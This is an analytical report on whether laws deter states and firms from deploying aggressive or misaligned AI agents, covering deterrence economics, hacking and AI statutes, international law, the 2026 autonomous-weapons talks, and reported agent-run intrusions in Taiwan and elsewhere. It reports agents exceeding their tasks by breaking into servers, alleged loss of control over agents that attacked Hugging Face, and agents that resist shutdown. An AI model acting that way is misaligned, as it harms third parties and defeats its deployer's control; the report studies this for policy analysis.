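# Do laws deter states and large firms from deploying aggressive or misaligned AI agents?

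## The question and the basic deterrence calculation

Deterrence means keeping someone from an act by making them expect to lose more than they gain from it. Lawmakers rely on it whenever they attach a penalty to a prohibition, and governments rely on it against one another. AI systems that can act on their own give both something new to deter. A company could use a few hundred such systems to copy designs and customer lists from a competitor's network. A government could send them into the computers that run an adversary's ports or power grid. The question is whether a law forbidding these acts would change what the company's directors or the government's ministers decide.

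This report is about autonomous agents, which are AI systems that use tools to plan and carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. In the law-review article *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) calls them "autopilots", in contrast to "copilots", which only produce content when a user asks for it. The deployer is the state or firm that uses an agent, whether or not it built the underlying model.

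An aggressive agent is one that someone has set to harm, spy on, deceive or sabotage a party other than its deployer. A misaligned agent pursues aims, or uses means, that its deployer did not intend. An agent that steals a rival's files on orders is aggressive but aligned with the firm that deployed it. If a firm asks an agent for a market survey and the agent breaks into a rival's server to get the numbers, the agent is misaligned, though the rival is harmed in either case. An agent can be both, for example if its deployer aims it at one target and it goes on to attack others.

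### Ordered attacks, tolerated risks and accidents

This report distinguishes three cases. In the first, the deployer wants an illegal attack and the agent obediently carries it out. In the second, the deployer releases an agent that it knows it cannot reliably control, perhaps for an ordinary purpose. In the third, the agent causes harm by accident, and the deployer had no good reason to expect it. The report focuses on the first two cases because each involves a decision that the threat of punishment might change. It uses accidents as evidence of what agents do when nobody has told them to attack, and of how victims and governments respond.

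*A Criminology of Machines* (2025) similarly distinguishes agents that faithfully carry out criminal aims from unlawful behaviour that nobody planned. Its examples of unplanned behaviour include pricing algorithms in Germany's petrol market, which learned to keep prices up together without instructions to collude. This distinction has no obvious place for the second case, though. If a petrol company discovers what its algorithm is doing and leaves it running, the result is no longer an accident.

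A lawsuit in California depends on this point. In July 2026, agents running on experimental models from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because the company tested "models it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This argument does not depend on OpenAI having wanted the attack. The state also says that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If those incidents happened before the attack, they could matter mainly as evidence of what the company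 knew.

These are all allegations so far. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) summed up the charge as deception and recklessness. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI", as quoted in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). That response is about fairness between companies and does not address what OpenAI knew.

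The *Model Penal Code*, which many American states have drawn on for their own statutes, contains the usual criminal-law definitions of these states of mind. A "person" under the code can be a corporation. A person acts purposely when they consciously aim to cause the result, and knowingly when they are aware that the result is practically certain. They act recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result, in a way that grossly departs from how a law-abiding person would behave.

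Ordering an attack is plainly purposeful. Tolerating a risk is harder to classify, because the Code treats knowledge of facts and knowledge of results differently. A person who is aware of a high probability that an agent ignores its limits counts as knowing that fact, unless they actually believe otherwise. To know that a result will follow, they must be practically certain of it. A firm can therefore know that its agents are unreliable and still be merely reckless about the break-in that follows, and its guilt then depends on which state of mind the particular offence requires. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a study of crimes involving AI agents, finds someone clearly liable in only one of 20 outcomes, where a user directly intends the crime and employs an agent to commit it.

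The same study gives a reason to aim threats at deployers rather than agents. Some scholars have proposed giving each agent a unique identifier and attaching penalties to it. But anyone can start a new instance under a new identifier, and that instance will have learned nothing from the earlier penalties.

### Why a deployer might hold back

*Beyond deterrence* (2023) credits the strategist Glenn Snyder, writing in 1961, with a distinction that most later work has kept. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty large enough to outweigh what the attacker can expect to gain, such as a heavy fine for breaking into a rival's network. Deterrence by denial reduces the expected gain by making the act unlikely to succeed, for example by making the network hard for agents to break into. A ban works mostly through punishment, though lawmakers can also support denial by requiring likely victims to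 secure their systems.

Some deployers will instead obey because they think they ought to. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, separates theories that explain legal obedience by sanctions from those that explain it by this sense of obligation. In the first group, the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin held that having a legal duty simply means facing a sanction for breaching it, and the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who looks at law only for its material consequences. In the second, the philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that people in a healthy legal system use its rules as standards for judging their own and other people's conduct, and may follow them when nobody is watching.

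The calculation below assumes that the deployer is Holmes's bad man, who cares about the law only because of its penalties. That seems the right place to start for deployers willing to attack knowingly, but it will overstate the temptation for everyone else. For example, a board made up entirely of Hart's citizens, who accept the law as a standard for their own conduct, would need no penalty.

### Becker's calculation

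The standard treatment of the bad man's choice comes from the economist Gary Becker, who first published it in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that article, assumes that a person commits an offence if the expected utility exceeds what they could get by putting their time and resources to some other use. Offenders need no special psychology on this view. They face different costs and benefits from other people. Write Y for the offender's income from the offence, f for the punishment in money terms and p for the probability of conviction. Then:

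EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

A risk-neutral person cares only about the average outcome, so utility is just money and the right-hand side simplifies to Y − p × f. Such a person offends if the extra gain over the best lawful alternative is greater than the expected penalty, p × f.

Agents call for one addition. They can damage the party that sends them out, and that loss arrives whether or not anybody traces the attack. With it, the rule for a deployer becomes:

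**deploy if G − K > p × S**

- G is the gain over the best lawful alternative.
- K is the damage that the deployer expects to suffer from its own agents.
- S is the sum of all the costs that others impose if they hold the deployer responsible. For a firm that could mean fines, damages, prison for executives and lost customers; for a state, trade sanctions or retaliation.
- p is the chance that someone detects the attack, times the chance that they then trace it to the deployer, times the chance that a sanction then follows.

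Suppose a firm expects to gain $100 million from raiding a competitor and to lose $10 million to damage from its own agents, for a net gain of $90 million. Suppose also that investigators detect half of such attacks, trace half of those they detect, and secure a sanction in 40 per cent of the cases they trace. These figures are invented, but none of the rates implies hopeless enforcement. The probability of a sanction is p = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, so nine attackers in ten escape. The threat of a sanction S outweighs the firm's net gain only if 0.1 × S is more than $90 million, so S must exceed $900 million, nine times the original gain.

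The threshold moves a good deal with the inputs:

| Change to the example | G − K | p | S must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $90m | 0.1 | $900m |
| Investigators detect every attack | $90m | 0.2 | $450m |
| Detection, tracing and sanction each half as likely | $90m | 0.0125 | $7.2bn |
| Better defences halve the expected gain | $40m | 0.1 | $400m |
| Expected damage from the firm's own agents rises to $60m | $40m | 0.1 | $400m |

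Modest weakness at every stage weakens deterrence more than it appears to, because the chances of success at each stage multiply. Halving the gain cuts the necessary penalty by more than half, since the firm's risk from its own agents stays the same. If that risk, K, is larger than the gain, G, the firm will not deploy the agents even without a law.

That last possibility matters for judging what a ban achieves, because part of S would exist without the ban. If exposure would cost the firm $300 million in lost customers even where raiding was legal, then on the same odds the law has to add only the other $600 million. If lost customers alone would cost it $1 billion, the firm would hold back anyway, and the ban would change nothing even if it seemed to be working. A law deters only deployers whose net gain is more than the expected cost without the law and less than the expected cost with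 it.

If an offender is risk-neutral, a one-in-ten chance of losing $900 million deters as well as a nine-in-ten chance of losing $100 million. Becker noted, however, that experienced judges think the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. On his reasoning, that would be true only if offenders enjoy risk. The rare, enormous penalty does more to deter offenders who dislike risk, which may well include a cautious board.

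Catching offenders costs money, while a fine only transfers it. In theory, then, the cheapest way to deter risk-neutral offenders is to catch very few and fine them very heavily. For companies, this policy has a limit that Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, called the deterrence trap. A corporation cannot be imprisoned, and a fine can take no more than everything it owns. In Coffee's example, a firm worth $10 million could make $1 million illegally with an 8 per cent risk of getting caught. Deterring it would take a fine of $12.5 million, more than the firm is worth. In the raiding example, no fine can deter a firm worth less than $900 million. The largest technology companies are worth far more than that, so the trap applies to them only when the stakes are much higher or the odds of punishment much lower.

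Every quantity in the formula is the deployer's own estimate, which may be wrong. Coffee noted that someone who does not realise they are committing a crime will see very little risk of arrest, and that safety violations often involve judgments that people can rationalise. So in the second case, managers who release an unreliable agent may never see themselves as making the calculation.

### What the formula leaves out

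Particular managers make a firm's decisions and other people pay the penalties, but the formula treats the firm as a single actor. Coffee argued that moderate corporate fines do not deter, while severe ones fall on people who are relatively blameless. Suppose the executive who approves the raid expects a $2 million bonus from it and plans to leave within three years. For that executive, G is the bonus and S is whatever penalty can still reach them after they leave, so a $900 million penalty on the company may hardly affect the decision. In 1981 Coffee proposed pursuing the firm and the individual together, partly because the stigma of a conviction affects a person more than a company. Coffee (2022) still described an awkward choice between holding executives responsible for the company's crimes, which goes against American legal tradition, and making shareholders pay, when limited liability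 caps what they can lose.

The calculation also leaves out time. Becker considers it only when he values a prison sentence as the discounted sum of lost earnings. But investigations and trials take years, and a later penalty deters less than an immediate one. To a firm that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, a $900 million penalty five years away is worth about $560 million today. To deter the firm as much as an immediate $900 million penalty, the delayed penalty would have to be about $1.45 billion. A minister who expects to be out of office by then may give the penalty almost no weight.

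A model of crime suits states better than one might expect. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* likens deterring cyberattacks to deterring crime, which governments can only do imperfectly, and contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, which aims at total prevention. But states raise a deeper difficulty, because no court has power over them as it does over an ordinary criminal. S then consists of whatever the victim and its allies choose to do. A government that cuts off trade or strikes back also hurts itself and may provoke something worse, whereas a judge loses nothing by fining a company. The attacker therefore has some reason to doubt that the government will act, and the last factor in p is largely a guess about that government's willingness to punish.

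## What the law forbids and whom it exempts

A penalty can deter a deployer only from acts that some rule forbids. Ordinary laws already forbid almost any deliberate attack by a firm on a rival. States have agreed on far fewer rules for one another, and they still argue over what several of those rules mean. They can also exempt their own agencies and chosen companies from laws that bind everyone else.

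### Ordinary laws that bind firms

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has. It is also a crime to knowingly send code or commands and intentionally cause damage with them. The act applies to firms as well as individuals, covers attempts, and protects practically any computer connected to the internet. Victims who suffer damage or loss can also sue, according to Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to 'Hack Back'* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. Having been attacked first is no excuse, so a firm may not break into a competitor's server even to delete files the competitor stole from it.

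These rules apply whatever tool a firm uses, so a firm that tells an AI agent to enter a rival's network is in the same legal position as one that tells an employee to do it.

The word "intentionally" makes the act hard to apply to a deployer who only tolerates a risk. Suppose managers order a market survey, knowing that their agents sometimes break into servers to finish a task, and the agents do it again. The act punishes reckless damage only when the offender's unauthorised access was intentional, so managers who were only reckless about the break-in may have committed no crime under it. California's civil suit against OpenAI concerns conduct closer to this than to an ordered attack.

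European law has a similar gap. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish anyone who intentionally and without authorisation breaches a security measure to enter an information system, at least when the case is not minor. It also covers damaging data and disrupting systems. A company is liable if one of its leaders commits the offence for its benefit, or if poor supervision by its leaders allows a person under its authority to do so. Because an AI agent is not a person in law, prosecutors may still have to find an employee who meant to break in, which would limit the supervision rule's use against careless deployers.

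Trade-secret law covers more of the cases where nobody ordered a theft. In the United States, the owner of a secret can sue a firm that acquired it knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means, which include electronic espionage. So if the agents in the market survey return with a competitor's confidential price list, managers who can see where it must have come from cannot safely keep it. The EU's 2016 trade-secrets directive also treats unauthorised copying as unlawful, and a firm that receives a secret through someone else breaks the rules if it ought to have known of the wrongdoing. The American criminal offence is harder to prove, because it requires knowledge and an intent to benefit someone other than the owner.

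Competition law covers only some of this conduct. The American Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, as well as monopolising a market or attempting to. The EU treaties forbid anti-competitive agreements and the abuse of a dominant position. A small firm that sabotages a larger one probably violates neither the Sherman Act nor the EU treaties, although it will have broken other laws. If two firms' pricing agents separately learn to keep prices high, as algorithms did in Germany's petrol market, there may be no agreement to prosecute.

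A new law against using agents to attack competitors would therefore add little where a firm orders the attack, but it could add more where a firm knowingly releases agents it can't control.

### What the AI laws add

The recent AI laws could have filled that gap, but they mostly require developers to plan, test and report. The table lists the main duties they impose. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the two laws that take effect in 2027.

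| Law | Start | Main duties for developers of the most powerful models |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Duties similar to California's, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
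| EU AI Act | August 2025 for general-purpose models | Test models for systemic risks and reduce those risks; report serious incidents without undue delay |

These duties fall on the model's developer. The three American laws do not require a retailer or bank that deploys agents built on someone else's model to publish a framework, however it uses the agents.

The California law also sets a high threshold. It addresses catastrophic risks, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The law lists a cyberattack that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight as one possible cause. But an attack that earns a firm $100 million at a competitor's expense would normally fall well below the threshold. The law does require a large developer to comply with its own published framework, though the developer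 chooses what to promise in it. If a developer promised never to release an agent it could not stop, releasing one would break the law.

The EU Act bans some AI practices outright, and most of these bans concern practices such as social scoring and some uses of facial recognition. The ban most relevant to aggressive agents covers AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. It might apply to an agent that tricked a rival's staff into ruinous decisions, but it would not apply to one that secretly copied the rival's designs. The victim of the copying would have to rely on the older laws.

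The pattern holds well beyond these four laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the EU and 19 countries and territories that host no frontier AI developer, including the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. It drew on the original legal texts and recorded 127 provisions that prohibit a use, capability or outcome of general-purpose AI. Of these, 39 were absolute bans, and 27 of those named no means of detecting a breach. Conditional bans named one more often, because they usually belong to regulatory systems that already have supervisors.

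Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues surveyed, 56 per cent did not specify who would detect a violation. The rest most often left the regulated party to monitor itself, and only 14 per cent of them, about eight provisions, identified an outside monitor. One prohibition concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerned offensive cyber capability.

The survey includes guidance, strategies and unpassed bills as well as law in force. Only about half of the prohibitions on particular uses, and a fifth of those on capabilities, were binding. It excludes the United States and China, and everything related to defence and national security. It also excludes general criminal law that does not specifically address AI-generated material or general-purpose AI, so finding no ban on offensive cyber capability does not mean that hacking with agents is legal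 in the places surveyed.

The figure of 27 out of 39 also doesn't show that nobody would catch offenders. The absolute bans are typically in criminal statutes and ethics charters, and police investigate burglary even though burglary statutes don't assign anyone to detect it. But a missing monitor matters a great deal when a breach leaves no obvious victim. For example, a company can break a rule against deploying an agent that resists shutdown without anyone outside the company finding out.

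### Exemptions for governments and the rules between states

Most of these laws exempt governments, at least in part. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence work by American law-enforcement and intelligence agencies. American trade-secret law exempts otherwise lawful activity by government bodies, but punishes theft more harshly when it benefits a foreign government. The EU's 2013 directive excludes states from its rules on corporate liability.

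The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and the exemption covers private contractors as well as armies. But if a contractor also sells the same system for civilian use, the Act applies to that use. Schwab and colleagues found comparable exemptions in many of the other places they studied.

International law has no special rules for AI agents, but the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Governments and scholars commonly judge whether a cyber operation counts as force by comparing its scale and effects with those of a physical attack. If a government's AI agents derailed trains and killed passengers, that would very likely be a use of force, while copying a ministry's emails would not. Lawyers disagree about the many cases in between, such as AI agents shutting a country's banks for a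 week without causing physical damage.

A second rule forbids intervention in another state's affairs. The International Court of Justice explained in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that unlawful intervention must involve coercion and concern matters that a state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy. Agents that altered the vote count in an election would meet both conditions, but agents that stole a party's campaign plans and kept them secret would not, because theft alone does not force a government to do anything.

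Many harmful operations involve neither force nor coercion. Whether these are illegal depends on how sovereignty is interpreted, and states disagree about that, so a deployer can pick the reading that suits it. France takes the view that a cyber operation against systems on its territory can violate its sovereignty even without force or coercion. The British government argued in 2018 that sovereignty is a general principle that creates no specific rule against cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention. A government that sends agents to wipe a few servers at a foreign port may have broken the law on the French view, but probably has not on the British view unless the damage amounts to coercion or force.

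The law of armed conflict adds stricter rules. Attackers may target only military objectives, must not cause civilian harm that would be excessive relative to the military advantage they expect, and must take precautions to spare civilians. These rules restrict how commanders use AI agents and could make it unlawful to attack with one that cannot be controlled. They do not forbid autonomous agents as such or apply to ordinary peacetime hacking.

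A state is responsible for breaking any of these rules only if the conduct counts as its own. The UN's International Law Commission set out the usual tests in 2001. A state is responsible for its own organs, such as an army or an intelligence agency, even when they exceed their instructions. It is also responsible for private groups that act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A state could not easily avoid responsibility by arguing that a ministry's AI agent disobeyed, since the ministry chose to use it. Misalignment might still affect whether the state broke a rule at all. For example, if coercion requires an intention to coerce, a state whose spying agent disrupted an election by mistake might not have intervened unlawfully.

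### Why so much spying breaks no agreed rule

No general treaty forbids espionage in peacetime. Most states punish foreign spies and also employ their own. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which a group of international lawyers wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber-defence centre, concludes that peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, although the method used might. Breaking into an embassy's archives, for instance, would violate diplomatic law.

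No treaty settles whether states may spy on each other. Some lawyers infer from how common spying is that states have accepted it. But governments nearly always hide what their spies do, which suggests they aren't claiming a right to do it. Anyone who shares the French view of sovereignty can also argue that entering a computer on foreign soil is a violation even if the intruder only reads files.

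Spying for business is a partial exception. In 2015 the United States and China each promised not to conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to give their companies a commercial advantage, and the G20 countries endorsed the same principle. That year a UN expert group also recommended that states not knowingly damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. These are political commitments without the force of a treaty.

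A government could thus send thousands of agents to copy an adversary's military and diplomatic files and make a fairly strong case that it had broken no international rule. The victim could still expel diplomats or impose sanctions, but in Becker's terms, present law itself creates almost no expected penalty. A general ban on aggressive agents would create one, though states would have to agree to it, and their most recent attempt to regulate autonomous weapons went badly.

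### The November 2026 weapons conference

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

The talks cover only part of what aggressive agents can do. The *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft kept by the Convention's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), describes these systems as combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. That includes an armed drone that picks its own targets but probably not an agent that steals files or disables a port's computers, so even a strong treaty would not have covered most cyber operations. The conference is still good evidence of how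 willing the leading military powers are to accept binding rules on autonomous systems.

Most parties wanted such rules. In September, Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reported that 76 states favoured starting negotiations, 70 of them parties to the Convention. On 22 October a coalition of 50 states called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by *The Guardian*. The group, led by Ireland, proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year.

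Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published a higher count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The two counts measure different things, since a state can favour a binding instrument without endorsing a particular timetable. The 70 parties in the lower count were already more than half of the 128.

The consensus rule made that majority much less useful. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the final days in Geneva. The main proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states had backed a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed all its operative parts and added "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the proposed protocol became a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone seemed to understand.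 The majority then gradually retreated to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still contained a commitment to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

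Løvold publishes with Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and much of this happened behind closed doors. But *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (Euronews, 2026) also reports that Russia was holding up the talks on the last day, and *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) describes the same weakened result.

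The objectors based their legal argument on existing humanitarian law. The United States largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with that law, according to Bot Mutiny. The Pentagon has set up its own working group on autonomous weapons. Russia has long maintained that existing law is sufficient, and its head of delegation in Geneva reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Israel also resisted a timetable for a binding instrument, and the United Kingdom did not join the Irish-led statement.

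This argument has some merit, because the law of armed conflict already applies to autonomous weapons. But that is no reason to think negotiating a clearer version would do harm. Military advantage is a simpler explanation, and ABC News reports that Russia and the United States both want fewer restrictions on developing these weapons.

The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit themselves to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. The wording of earlier mandates supports both readings. In 2021 the parties told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked it to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument (United Nations, 2025). The parties were therefore already using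 "elaborate" five years ago, but they now apply it to an instrument rather than to possible measures. Until they adopt an instrument, and perhaps afterwards if it is not binding, a state that deploys autonomous weapons faces only the law that existed before the conference.

### Licensing companies to attack

A state can also extend part of its own exemption to private firms. On 12 August 2026 President Donald Trump signed *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a White House memorandum that creates a programme for vetted American companies to carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups.

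The companies may conduct two kinds of operations. In surveillance operations, they secretly enter computers without the owner's permission to gather information, including information for later attacks. In effects operations, they manipulate, disrupt or destroy systems and data. Both would ordinarily be crimes under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The programme relies on the act's exemption for law enforcement by placing every operation under federal control. Legally, the hacking becomes the government's own activity, which the company carries out on the government's behalf.

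A director from the Department of Justice and another from the Department of Homeland Security run the programme. They must review each operation, coordinate with each other and give written approval before the company acts. They may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. If a company finds it has exceeded its approved limits, for instance by hitting an American's computer, it must stop and report the error. The departments may also require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract.

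The published text does not mention AI agents or bar companies from using them. But written approval for each operation would be hard to reconcile with agents that choose new targets as they go.

Foreign governments are not permissible targets, but this exclusion covers only groups that are an institutional part of a foreign government or operate wholly under its direction. Officials must assume a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A gang that a foreign intelligence service protects and occasionally hires would therefore remain a permissible target.

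The case for the programme is that there are too many criminals for the government to pursue alone. American victims reported losing over $20.8 billion to such crime in 2025, according to White House figures in HSToday's *President Trump Expands Federal Cyber Efforts Against Transnational Criminal Networks*. In *Missed the Marque*, Hardy (2026) cites the analyst Tom Uren's argument that the FBI can pursue only the most important groups, while military and intelligence hackers have other priorities. Uren called the memorandum "unexpectedly measured", and the approval rules support that description. A rival bill from Senator Mike Lee would have revived letters of marque, the licences governments once gave private ships to seize enemy vessels, and let the hackers split their profits with the government.

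Hardy nonetheless expects the programme to attract too few capable companies. It offers no clear pay, and no court has tested whether the law-enforcement exemption protects a private firm. Hardy also objects that the programme leaves out state-linked hackers, who do the most damage. This objection holds for units that belong to a government, but less so for gangs that work with one.

Including those gangs creates a different danger, because a government may retaliate if hackers it favours come under attack. Coker (2026), in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, reported warnings about escalation and mistaken attribution. CSIS, a Washington think tank, judged in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* that the memo lacked details its success would depend on.

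An American licence has no force abroad, either. Cooley warns that a participating company could face prosecution or lawsuits in the country whose computers it enters. Under international law, the United States would probably be responsible for what the company did, because the government would control each operation. The memorandum requires every operation to respect the United States' international obligations, yet it authorises secret entry into foreign computers. These provisions are consistent only if the United States thinks that such entry does not always violate international law, a position much closer to the British view of sovereignty than to the French one.

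The directors had 60 days, until 11 October, to establish operating procedures. Under the memorandum, no company can receive approval for an operation until those procedures exist. On 15 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was moving to staff the programme's leadership and had not resolved how to pay companies or protect them legally. It is unclear whether officials had adopted some procedures by then, and part of the framework is in a classified annex.

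## What states and firms gain from aggressive agents

Deployers who attack on their own behalf can expect clear rewards, unlike the companies in the American licensing programme. In the deterrence formula, G is the gain from these rewards over the best lawful alternative. Agents can raise G by making attacks cheaper, faster and easier to run in large numbers. They may also make attacks easier to deny, and some deployers will worry that their rivals already use agents.

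### Lower cost per target

An attacker pays a fixed cost F to build or buy a system and a cost c for each target, so attacking n targets costs F + c × n. When people do the work, F is small and c is large, because skilled staff may spend days on each network. Using agents shifts most of the expense into F.

As an invented example, suppose skilled staff cost $20,000 per target, while an agent system costs $500,000 to build and then $1,000 per target to run. The agents are cheaper for anyone with more than 26 targets, and at 200 targets they cost $700,000 instead of $4 million. They also make smaller victims worth attacking. A spy wouldn't spend $20,000 on staff to steal files worth $5,000, but might spend $1,000 once the system exists. The Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks* argues that wastewater plants have become far more worthwhile targets now that hackers can run vast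 numbers of attacks in parallel.

An intrusion in Taiwan shows both kinds of cost. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*, by Liu for CNN, reports the Israeli firm Dream's finding that up to eight agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 user accounts and extracted 2,500 personnel records over four days in July 2026. The operation also reached the nuclear safety agency, the government's IT suppliers and at least seven energy companies. Dream concluded that "the cost of running a competent attack has collapsed". Yet in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first 'near-autonomous' AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, the same firm says that a system this effective needs careful adjustment and takes more work than just running a model. The two statements are consistent if the first is about c and the second is about F.

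F is falling too, because attackers can buy or copy what others have built. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, describes a Chinese start-up of about ten people that sold hacking software to at least four groups for between $44,500 and $74,000. At the higher price, an agent system in the example above would pay for itself by the fourth target. Some attackers paid nothing. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that hackers adapted Artex, a system of AI agents that tests networks for weaknesses. A Chinese engineer had released it as a defensive tool in the summer of 2026. The developer removed the public code in October, but copies still circulate.

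Aggressive agents can be very cheap to run. In one intrusion with Artex, the agents that planned the attack read about 1.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. In late 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek charged 28 cents per million tokens of new input, a price at which that reading would cost about $390. The full bill would have been higher because it would include the models' output and the agents that carried out the plans, but even several times that amount is small compared with a skilled intruder's monthly salary.

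### Speed and scale

The intrusion that used those tokens was part of the largest agent-run campaign that a security firm has described in detail. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes how the attackers, which it calls Vapor Panda, combined Artex with DeepSeek and a second commercial model. In the 11 days from 17 October, they targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms providers and 19 American organisations in fields such as semiconductors, pharmaceuticals and defence.

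The number of successful break-ins is much less certain. Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's estimate that about 70 per cent of the targets, roughly 140 organisations, were either confirmed victims or probable ones in which it had moderate confidence. But The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives only nine organisations where CrowdStrike confirmed what the intruders did once inside. The higher figure therefore depends heavily on how CrowdStrike grades weaker evidence. Even nine serious intrusions in 11 days would still be a good result for a small team.

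Adam Meyers, a senior CrowdStrike executive, told Kapko that over the past 15 years human intruders had typically entered up to 40 commands an hour, and that with Artex the rate could exceed 1,500. Many of those extra commands achieve nothing. A Dutch institute that looks for security flaws said that an agent took full control of one of its own systems in 12 minutes in September, but made more than 450,000 requests during the attack. The waste hardly matters to an attacker who pays almost nothing for each request. The speed is a large advantage, because an intruder with full control after 12 minutes may have copied the important files before anyone on the security team reads the first alert.

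TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, found that hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving AI routine tasks and using it to write malicious software. The published account doesn't include the number of attacks, the starting date or the counting method, so the claim is hard to check. The reported increase also covers both hackers who use AI as an assistant and those who let agents run an operation. CrowdStrike's count of agent-run attacks rose from about 45 in September to 126 by 30 October, although some of that increase may have come from analysts learning what to look for.

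Agents have so far increased what skilled attackers can do more than they have replaced the need for skill. Vapor Panda's operators gave the agents instructions at important moments. According to CrowdStrike, the tools let "a small team" pursue more targets than it could by hand. In SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems*, the security executive Kevin Surace called the July attack only "near-autonomous" because people still chose the targets, set the objectives and assembled the system. Agents also still need a weakness to exploit; "it's not magic," Meyers said in *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026).

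A smaller team also helps anyone planning something illegal because fewer people know about it. A company that needed three employees to raid its competitors would have a much better chance of keeping the secret than one that needed 30, each of them a possible whistleblower.

### How firmly the evidence points to governments

Journalists and security firms often describe attackers as "state-linked", a term that can cover anyone from an army unit to a freelancer who sometimes sells to one. Under the International Law Commission's tests, proof that the hackers were Chinese would not be enough to make China responsible.

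The link is weakest in the Taiwan case. Dream found internal messages in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, but did not attribute the attack to any group. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion and said it had determined the source, but disclosed only that the hackers were overseas. The ministry also said the attack combined agents with conventional hacking, while headlines described it as fully autonomous.

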